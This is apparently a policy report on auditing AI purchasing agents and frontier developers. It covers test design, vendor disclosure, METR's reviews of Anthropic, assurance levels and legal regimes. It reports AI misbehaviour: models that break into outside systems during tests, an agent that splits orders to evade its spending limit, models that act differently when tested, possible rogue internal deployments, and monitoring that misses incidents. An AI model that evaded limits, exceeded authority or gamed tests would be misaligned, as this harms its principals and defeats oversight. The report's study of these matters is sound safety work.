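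Graders can also disagree about what counts as a failure. Suppose two people read the messages from 1,000 negotiations, looking for misleading statements to suppliers. Each flags 20, but only five are on both lists.

| | Second grader flags it | Second grader does not |
|---|---|---|
| First grader flags it | 5 | 15 |
| First grader does not | 15 | 965 |

The two graders agree on 970 of the 1,000 negotiations (97%), but on only five of the 35 that at least one of them flagged. The failure rate is 0.5% if both must object and 3.5% if one objection is enough, so an auditor should publish both figures, along with the graders' instructions.

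AI graders are cheaper but need clear instructions. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade runs without the list of checks for each task, four missed more than half of the failed runs. Li and colleagues avoided most of this problem by having a program inspect the final database for wrong, missing or extra changes. This works well for checking spending limits but not for detecting misleading promises to suppliers.

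The program also detected failures that would not have been apparent from the agents' own records. Many failed attempts ended normally after a series of valid commands, so a log without error messages is poor evidence that an agent did the right thing.

Finally, some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. More tests of the same kind would not solve this, because they would still only measure behaviour during tests. Auditors can make their tests look like ordinary work and compare the results with a random sample of real orders. If an agent does much better in tests than in use, auditors should give its test results little weight, whatever the cause.

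### What vendors disclose

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first public database of deployed agents, and it found that developers disclosed a lot about capabilities but little about safety. Staufer and colleagues followed it with a more detailed survey, looking for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 products. They relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not test the agents. A second researcher checked every entry, and the companies had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

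Nine products came with results from capability tests, but 25 had no published results from the company's own safety tests. Business platforms had the most safety information missing, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with some public information in all eight safety categories.

Published results can also lack the numbers needed to interpret them. Kaur reviewed nine safety documents from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful cases and tests. That result, from Anthropic's document on Claude 2, an old model, was that four of 328 prompts led to harmful answers. But Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report what share of those answers were harmful, a figure that matters more to users.

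### A specimen report for the purchasing agent

A report on the purchasing agent could fit on one page. The figures below are invented, and the last column is a judgement about what a well-organised company could fill in now.

**Agent:** purchasing agent, version 4.2, with the version of its underlying model

**Authority:** up to $10,000, including outstanding orders

**Period:** October 2026, covering 2,000 orders

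**Expires:** on 31 January 2027, or earlier if the model or the agent's authority changes

| Line | Result | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|
| Company's agents on its list | 40 of an estimated 50 | Partly, because some agents look like people using browsers |
| Permissions used in three months | 9 of 24 | Yes |
| Orders with a complete log on the buyer's side | 1,940 of 2,000 | Yes, if the vendor supplies the logs |
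| Orders matched with the supplier's log | Blank | No, because the logs have no common reference number |
| Test purchases that succeeded on all 20 tries | 142 of 200 | Yes, but only on the company's own tests |
| Tests in which the agent exceeded a limit lowered during negotiations | 0 of 3,000, so probably below 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Real orders over the limit | 8 of 2,000, or 4 per 1,000 | Yes, using bank records to find unlogged orders |
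| Negotiations with misleading statements | 5 to 35 per 1,000, depending on the graders | Not reliably |
| Human interventions | 12 per 1,000 orders | Yes |
| Planted bad orders that staff caught | 14 of 20 | Yes |
| Bad test orders that both the agent and its checking agent missed | 7 of the 10 that either missed | Yes |
| Typical time to detect and stop a planted fault | 2 hours and 10 minutes | Yes, if the agent has a stop control |
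| Changes since the last full test | Three to instructions, one to tools, none known to the model | Partly, because the developer may not announce changes |
| Comparison with other vendors | Blank | No, because there are no common tests or denominators |

The report deliberately has no overall score, because an agent that keeps excellent logs but occasionally spends ten times its limit should not score well. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their reliability average, because a rare disaster would barely lower an average of many good results.

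The lines are more useful together. In this example the agent passed all 3,000 tests with a lowered limit, but eight of the month's 2,000 real orders exceeded the limit. If the true rate of such orders were 1 in 1,000, eight or more would occur by chance in only about one month out of 900. The agent must be overspending in a way that the tests do not cover, perhaps by placing several small orders at once. The auditor should examine those eight orders first and withhold a clean opinion on the spending limit until someone finds the cause.

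## How far outside auditors can see into AI developers

Suppose the auditor investigates the purchasing agent's eight orders over the limit and finds that the vendor's software correctly compared every payment with the limit, but the model had split large purchases into smaller ones that each passed. The auditor wants to know why the model did this and whether it will do it again. The vendor probably can't answer, because it rents the model from a developer that trained it on private data and runs it on its own computers.

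### The model under the agent

An auditor can learn a lot by testing an agent from the outside. If the agent respects a lowered limit in 3,000 test purchases, the auditor can report that without knowing how the model works. To answer other questions, the auditor needs the developer's help.

| Question about the purchasing agent | Who or what could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the model change between the tests and the bad orders? | The developer's release records |
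| Did training reward closing a deal more than obeying a limit? | The developer's training records |
| Does the model behave better when it recognises a test? | The model's full reasoning, which customers may not see |
| Have other vendors' agents split orders too? | The developer's incident reports and other customers' logs |

If anyone can download a model, a vendor can keep the same version for as long as it likes and an auditor can examine the model file, but the file does not include the training records.

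Most vendors depend on three developers, so the auditors of hundreds of vendors could reuse one audit of each developer, as financial auditors reuse a report on a client's payroll provider. This would cost much less than letting every vendor's auditor into the developer's offices. But if the developer's auditor missed a fault, every vendor relying on the report could get a clean opinion it did not deserve.

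### Four levels of assurance

How much a vendor's auditor can rely on a developer's audit report depends on what the developer's auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues divide audits of developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Audits last longer at higher levels, from a limited period at AAL-1 to continuous verification at AAL-4.

| Level | What auditors see | What they take on trust | What they can conclude |
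|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, mostly about one system | Much of what the company tells them | How that system behaves, if the company's information is right |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, including how the company is run | Fewer of the company's statements | How well the company manages its risks as a whole |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Little | Much the same as AAL-2, with more confidence |
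| AAL-4 | Enough to detect a company that is trying to fool them | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | That the company has not deceived them about anything important |

Suppose a developer claims to warn vendors before every change to a model. An AAL-1 auditor might read the policy and a few of the warnings. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview the engineers and compare the warnings with the release records. An AAL-3 auditor might watch releases as they happen, and an AAL-4 auditor would also have to establish that the developer was not making changes outside the systems it had shown the auditor.

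In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone had reached. They recommended it as a starting point for all developers of leading models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more audits, but this gives them no obvious reason to understate what auditors can already do.

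Access has improved quickly since then. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, describes a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working on a problem. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Tests of public products could not have settled whether this was so, because the answer depended on how the companies used their models internally.

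In October, soon after several developers pledged in a White House accord to work with outside evaluators, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The team has six members (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these "embedded" evaluators can watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about its release and question employees directly.

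That access looks at least as deep as AAL-2 requires. It falls well short of AAL-4, because employees see only what their company shows them, and a company intent on deception could hide a project from both its staff and the evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, so two developers could both claim to have embedded evaluators while giving them very different access.

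### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developer did not intend. It bases this on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The report also includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, but this is no substitute for an outside check.

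In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed that section using only the internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. Those limits will become a weaker reason as the models improve.

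Jurkovic and colleagues found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk had there been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In an earlier review, an outsider with modest access found flaws in a developer's evidence. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside the report, such as METR's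 own tests of the model.

METR's next look at the subject, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more information, in the form of a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Such a specific disagreement is more useful to a reader than a general comment that the evidence is thin.

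However, readers cannot check most of the evidence. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the removed information. Even with access to the evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

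Anthropic had more formal power over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, since it could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing. The reviewers had seen much less, so there was less to withhold. Deeper access will often make an auditor's conclusions better informed but harder for anyone else to verify.

### Unreleased models and the record of misbehaviour

Developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before selling them, so an audit at release can come too late. In October 2026, METR proposed a way to inform the public about the risk of losing control of such models. Investigators would survey the misbehaviour a company has already observed, then test whether that record understates the risk.

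Outside access matters because companies can miss incidents in their own records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Preparing to share transcripts with METR had improved Anthropic's own search before METR read any of them.

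Investigators could plant examples of misbehaviour to estimate how much a company's monitoring system misses, much as an auditor can plant bad orders to test a company's staff. If the system flagged 80% of the planted cases, it would probably miss at least one in five real ones. It could miss more, because a capable model may hide its misbehaviour better than an investigator imitating it.

To survey the record of incidents, auditors need access to incident reports, transcripts and the staff who investigated them. To test that record, they also need the unreleased model, its raw reasoning and permission to attack the monitoring. Developers have already allowed some of this for short periods. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood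 Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues that three-week visits are not enough. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model that might try to subvert its training or oversight:

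1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would notice.

A visiting tester can check the second claim and part of the fourth. Checking the first requires training records, and checking the third requires months of internal logs, so both depend on the kind of lasting access that Anthropic has begun to give METR. Apollo has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it is hard to see how a visiting tester could check what a model did in the months before the visit.

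### Inspecting something secret

Developers want to keep both their own secrets, such as a model's weights, and their customers' secrets from auditors. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency has to confirm that a plant makes fuel for power stations and not material for bombs. But the centrifuge design is a commercial secret and could help another country build a bomb. Under an arrangement from 1983, inspectors can ask to enter the centrifuge halls without notice several times a year. The operator must let them in within two hours, which is enough time to cover sensitive equipment but not to rebuild the plant's pipes. Inspectors also weigh the uranium going in and out, measure how enriched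 it is, and wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles can reveal enrichment above the declared level.

Much of the approach used in nuclear inspections would suit model weights. Auditors can test a model on the developer's computers without taking a copy, just as inspectors can measure uranium without seeing the centrifuge drawings. For tests that examine the weights directly, auditors can run their own software on an isolated computer at the developer's site and leave with only the results. To check that the tested model is the one serving customers, they can compare the two files' hashes, which reveal nothing useful about the weights. A dishonest developer could report a false hash, so auditors would have to watch the calculation or control the computer that does it.

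Weighing uranium is a harder method to apply to AI. It can show that material has left a plant, but someone can copy a model without changing the original, and a developer could train a model that it never declares. An auditor could look for the computing time that an undeclared model would use. A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its declared work explains 65 million of them, the auditor should ask about the other 7 million. Idle time and failed jobs might explain the gap, but so might an undeclared model. To check, the auditor would need computing records, which Anthropic lists as commercially sensitive.

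Customer data poses a different problem because it belongs to people who never agreed to the audit. Removing names may not be enough, since a supplier could recognise a negotiation from the number of servers and the date. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive material on-site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having AI summarise it for the rest.

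A summary's reliability depends on the model that writes it. If the developer's own model summarises the evidence about itself, the auditor is relying on the model under audit. The auditor could avoid this by running a different, publicly downloadable model on an isolated computer, which would also keep customers' data from going to a competitor. The auditor should also choose some records at random and have a team member compare the originals with their summaries, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated some of the pollution readings.

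### What an internal audit team would add

Some evidence will stay inside the company whatever access outsiders negotiate. Most large companies have an internal audit department that examines how the organisation is run, reports directly to the board, and is designed to see everything. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) ask what such a department would do at an AI developer.

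Outside audits of an AI developer can be divided into three layers. Model audits check, for example, whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do. Audits of the surrounding systems check things such as who can access the model's weights and whether monitoring works in practice. Governance audits examine who can stop a release and whether warnings reach the board. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, delay releases the most, and their findings go out of date fastest. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay current longest.

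Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing outside checks on developers covered governance or compliance with the developers' own safety policies. Most outside evaluators tested particular abilities or safeguards, while certificates such as SOC 2 covered security. An internal team could fill this gap, even before a model is released, when outsiders have usually seen least. A European code of practice that many developers have signed already requires them to make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about how they manage the most serious risks.

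An internal auditor at the developer could be particularly useful to the purchasing agent's vendor by comparing every model change with the notices sent to vendors to find the changes that nobody announced. An outside auditor could then repeat a sample of those comparisons instead of starting from nothing.

Internal auditors are employees, though, and shortly before Knight Capital lost $460 million, its reviewers had confirmed that its controls worked. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a team led by an employee, with outside specialists doing some of the work. The employee could handle the most sensitive material, and the specialists would add some independence. The board would still decide what to publish, so internal audit is better at helping a company find its own problems than at convincing outsiders.

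### What developers fear and what auditors fear

Developers have good reasons to worry about security. An auditor who works with several of them holds secrets that each would like to keep from the others, and is an obvious target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents from 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Testing can also cause harm. All four break-ins by Claude happened in tests that an outside partner had built, and a configuration error had connected the models to the internet when they were supposed to be in a simulation.

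These incidents justify restricting how auditors handle information, but not what they may look at. Gomez and colleagues list several ways to limit the danger, including tiers of access, isolated "clean rooms" for the most sensitive documents, and limits on how long or how quickly an auditor can read them. A clean room slows the work, but it lets the auditor see documents that the developer would never email.

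Cost is a weaker objection for the biggest developers. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for this kind of evaluation. A smaller developer could not afford anything similar and would need a shorter audit or a shared fund.

Requiring an audit before each release could delay models, but an audit that does not hold up releases may arrive too late to be useful. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a two-month audit before each release would take up more than half of that time. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review 97 days after the date Anthropic's report applied to, and by then METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR favours assessing a company at regular intervals over testing each model at its release. This would cause less delay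 and would cover models that the company uses only internally.

Auditors' main complaint about scope is that the company can choose what they examine. A developer that asks a tester whether its model helps with biological weapons may get a truthful report and still not know whether its agents obey spending limits. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra wants outsiders to investigate the important questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other developers could then copy what works, independent scientists could challenge the conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators are too friendly to developers.

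Brundage and colleagues rely more on expert conclusions drawn from confidential evidence. The public would get a redacted report, and the board and sometimes a regulator would get the full version. Cotra's approach is better for questions scientists don't yet know how to answer, since a respected auditor's confident opinion could hide a poor argument. For a narrow claim, such as whether a developer announced every model change, readers need only an accurate opinion, not the release records.

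Control over publication matters most when the auditor also depends on the company for money or access. In its October announcement, Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, and Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic accepts that pooled or government funding would be better but says neither exists yet. METR discloses that companies it has assessed have given it free access to models, which it also uses for its own research.

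A reasonable contract would let the developer remove secrets from the report but not change or block its conclusions. The report would have to show where something was removed and how much it mattered. METR's November reports came close to this. The contract could also let a second auditor read the full text and decide whether each removal was necessary, because neither the developer nor the first auditor can judge that impartially.

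Auditors of purchasing agents could do their work with much less information than METR needed. They want to know which model version ran on which day, what the developer changed, and whether and how often its monitoring caught agents exceeding their authority. None of this would help a competitor train a better model. Developers could give it to vendors' auditors now, in a standard form, while continuing to argue with METR about the rest.

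## Who could make audits of AI agents binding

Developers have little reason to give vendors' auditors a list of model changes unless they face a penalty for refusing. Visa can fine a bank and Chrome can reject a certificate, but no platform has similar power over every AI agent. That leaves governments, insurers and large buyers to make audits binding. Governments have so far focused mostly on the developers of the largest models rather than the vendors whose agents place orders.

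### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell agents and host other vendors' agents, are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four commitments:

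1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The White House accord closely resembles American financial reporting after Enron, but it has no regulator, no penalties and no board that inspects auditors. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump himself described it as "morally binding". A company that falsely claimed to have kept its promises might still be charged with deceiving customers, as TRUSTe was over the checks it skipped.

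The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for those controls |
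| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The last of these is only an aim, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors also have no date by which they must finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before any auditing had begun.

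Desai objects that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another assessor, also asks for rules, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both critics work in the industry that sells these audits, and strict rules would keep out some of their cheaper competitors. But the accord does leave these terms undefined, and Robin Jia, a computer scientist with no audits to sell who is quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, also questions putting so much faith in self-policing.

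Trump's AI task force has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders is building a system for developers to report hacks and other incidents, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The accord does not cover a vendor that rents its model. An audit of OpenAI's controls might reassure the server buyer that the model is unlikely to hack a supplier, but it would not show how the vendor's software handles a spending limit.

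### European and American law

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest powers now in force. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, or appoint independent experts to evaluate them. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and can restrict the model's sale or remove it from the European market.

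Developers of the most powerful models must also test them under standardised protocols. Official European standards for this do not exist yet, so developers mostly rely on a voluntary code of practice. The code calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception could be easy to use because so few evaluators exist.

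The purchasing agent's auditor would get more help from a less prominent duty, which requires developers to give companies that build on their models documentation of what the models can and cannot do, and to keep it up to date. A vendor could compare successive versions of this documentation, although the Act does not require a warning before every change.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply directly to vendors. They cover agents that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, for example, but not agents that only buy servers. Most of these vendors can assess their own compliance. They would be legally presumed to comply if they followed official standards, but those standards are late. Partly because of this delay, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules by up to 16 months.

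Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers when it passed SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks and whether its internal controls work. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. The developer must give the auditor whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, according to Wilson Sonsini.

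California and New York have similar laws that don't require audits. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Congress had three serious bills before it in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

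| Law or bill | Who checks the developer | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission or its experts | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | An auditor the developer hires | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Independent verification organisations | Up to $1 million per violation per day in the July version |
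| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft bill) | Government evaluators inside the company | Blocked release, and liability for unintended actions that harm others |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, 200 times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier with access to their records at any time. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that roughly five companies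 fall in this top group.

The verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Two verifiers could easily disagree, because there is no agreed way to measure the risk or the benefits. King, a researcher at a Washington think tank, prefers this flexibility to writing detailed technical standards into law, because good practice will change. That is a fair defence for a new field, but the flexibility makes the verifier's independence especially important.

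The July version defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An agent that overspends by $10,000 falls far below this threshold. The revised FRONTIER Act and the other two bills also focus on advanced models and their developers, so probably none of the three would apply to an ordinary agent vendor.

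Their prospects are uncertain too. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups have asked the Senate to make independent audits compulsory. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own that is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

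One kind of state scheme does aim at ordinary agents. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article, reports that states are building voluntary verification markets for everyday risks, including unreliable business agents. Vendors need an incentive to join, such as the defence against some injury and property lawsuits that a California bill introduced in 2025 would have given certified developers. This defence could attract many vendors, but a customer harmed by a badly tested agent might lose in court because a careless verifier had approved it.

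### Insurers

Insurers have promoted safety testing before. In 1893 they worried that the electric lights at the Chicago World's Fair would start a fire, and William Merrill, an electrical inspector, examined the wiring. The next year, Merrill used insurers' money to open the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. The insurers wanted honest results because they paid for burnt buildings. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money, which made it an auditee-pays model.

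Many insurers are now trying to avoid covering AI instead of testing it. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to check whether a customer's agents obey their spending limits.

Their main fear is that many customers will make claims at once. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing $1 million because of its agent:

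10,000 × 1/1,000 × $1 million = $10 million a year on average

If the losses are independent, the insurer will have more than 20 claims in about one year out of 600. If every agent runs on the same model and all the losses come from one fault, the insurer will usually pay nothing but could owe $10 billion in a single year. The average annual payout is still $10 million, but the insurer has to hold far more money in reserve or refuse to cover so many users of one model.

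Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company, has offered policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London since 2025. Insurers like these, along with AIUC, can influence agent vendors directly by charging more to cover an agent that fails its tests, or by refusing to cover it. But a vendor can go without insurance unless a customer or a law requires it.

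Lawsuits could make it harder for vendors to go without insurance. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. If courts regularly make vendors pay for what their agents do, vendors will want insurance and insurers will want evidence. It is still unclear which laws apply, so insurers have trouble pricing the risk.

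### Government buyers

A government can require an audit of anything it buys, usually without a new law. Its contract can bind the vendor even if another company trained the underlying model. A city buying an AI purchasing agent could require the results of 3,000 test purchases with a lowered limit and refuse any vendor that did not supply them.

Cloud services used by American federal agencies already generally need a security authorisation that relies on an outside assessment. For AI, a White House memo from April 2025 requires agencies to test systems with important effects on people's rights or safety before using them. Agencies may rely on the vendor's evidence, and the memo does not generally require an outside audit.

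The Defense Department's experience shows why outside checks may be necessary. For years, contractors only had to declare that they protected sensitive information, and inspectors found that many did not. In 2019 the department announced a certification scheme, CMMC, that would require many contractors to pass an outside assessment. CMMC requirements did not appear in contracts until November 2025, so making audits binding through procurement can take years when a department applies one rule to its whole supply chain.

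A contractor that breaks its promises can lose the contract. If it lies about having kept them in order to get paid, the government can sue for triple damages. In 2025 Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business paid $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements in defence contracts.

Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden the Illinois audit requirement, left states free to set rules for their own purchases. Each state might write its own requirements, as each of the five card networks once did. States could avoid this by naming the same tests in their contracts.

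### Who should do the checking

Whoever requires an audit must also decide whether officials or private firms should conduct it. Stein and colleagues looked for a pattern in nine existing regimes for aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial products, online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

The study scored each industry on several conditions. For example, it measured how uncertain an industry's risks were by the length of its ISO standards and the share still under development. It used a standard index of market concentration to measure how far a few firms dominated, and the number of Google News results to measure how much the public cared. It then compared the scores with how far public bodies took part in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. These measures are rough, since a long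 standard may mean that an industry understands its risks well. With only nine cases, one unusual industry could also change the pattern.

Stein and colleagues derive a three-step method from the comparison. A government first asks whether the risks and the difficulty of checking call for a public body. If not, it asks who could do the work most efficiently. It then assigns each part of the audit to a suitable auditor.

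One recommendation for advanced AI is that public bodies take part directly in safety tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Under the same proposal, private firms under public supervision could audit a developer's management and security, and run tests that need only a model's answers. Most tests of a purchasing agent need only the model's answers, so they would not need government testers.

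Public bodies might need hundreds of employees for AI audits in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union, as they do in nuclear safety and the life sciences. Stein and colleagues call their staffing figures rough first estimates. A government that hired that many people quickly could take the few specialists the private sector has.

### What happens when a test matters

Compulsory tests would give companies a stronger reason to chase good scores. In Dave and colleagues' simulated market, six companies divide their budgets among research, safety and product improvements over 40 months. A tester publishes their scores, 51 groups of customers choose among the companies, and investors, the media and a regulator react. Language models make the organisations' decisions in some runs and simple rules make them in others.

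The simulation gives every company six abilities, including coding and safety, and each test weights them differently. The main result is the gap between a company's score and how well it serves the customers whose needs best match the test. In a simplified example with two abilities, a test counts coding for 80% of the score and safety for 20%, while customers value them equally. A company starts with 60 points in each and can add 10 points to one.

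| Investment | Test score | Value to customers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Coding | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68 | 65 | 3 |
| Safety | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62 | 65 | −3 |

Customers gain equally from either investment, but coding raises the score four times as much. A company that wants a high score will choose coding even if nobody there intends to cheat.

Dave and colleagues tested only one intervention, which was keeping the questions and their weights secret. The results were mixed and depended on which abilities the secret questions rewarded. They did not test compulsory audits, fines or independent auditors, so the simulation cannot show whether an audit law would work. It does suggest that legislators who make a test compulsory should worry about what the test leaves out. For example, a law that rewarded agents only for staying within spending limits could produce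 agents that never overspend but mislead suppliers.

### The case against compulsory audits

Compulsory audits would cost small companies proportionally more. The Defense Department estimated that an outside CMMC assessment, with the related yearly declarations, would cost a small contractor about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. Each year, that would take 3.5% of revenue from a vendor with $1 million in annual sales and practically nothing from one with $1 billion. Illinois exempts small developers through a revenue threshold, and the FRONTIER Act does much the same, but an exemption for agents should depend on how much the agents are authorized to spend. Short automatic tests would also cost far less than sending assessors to an office.

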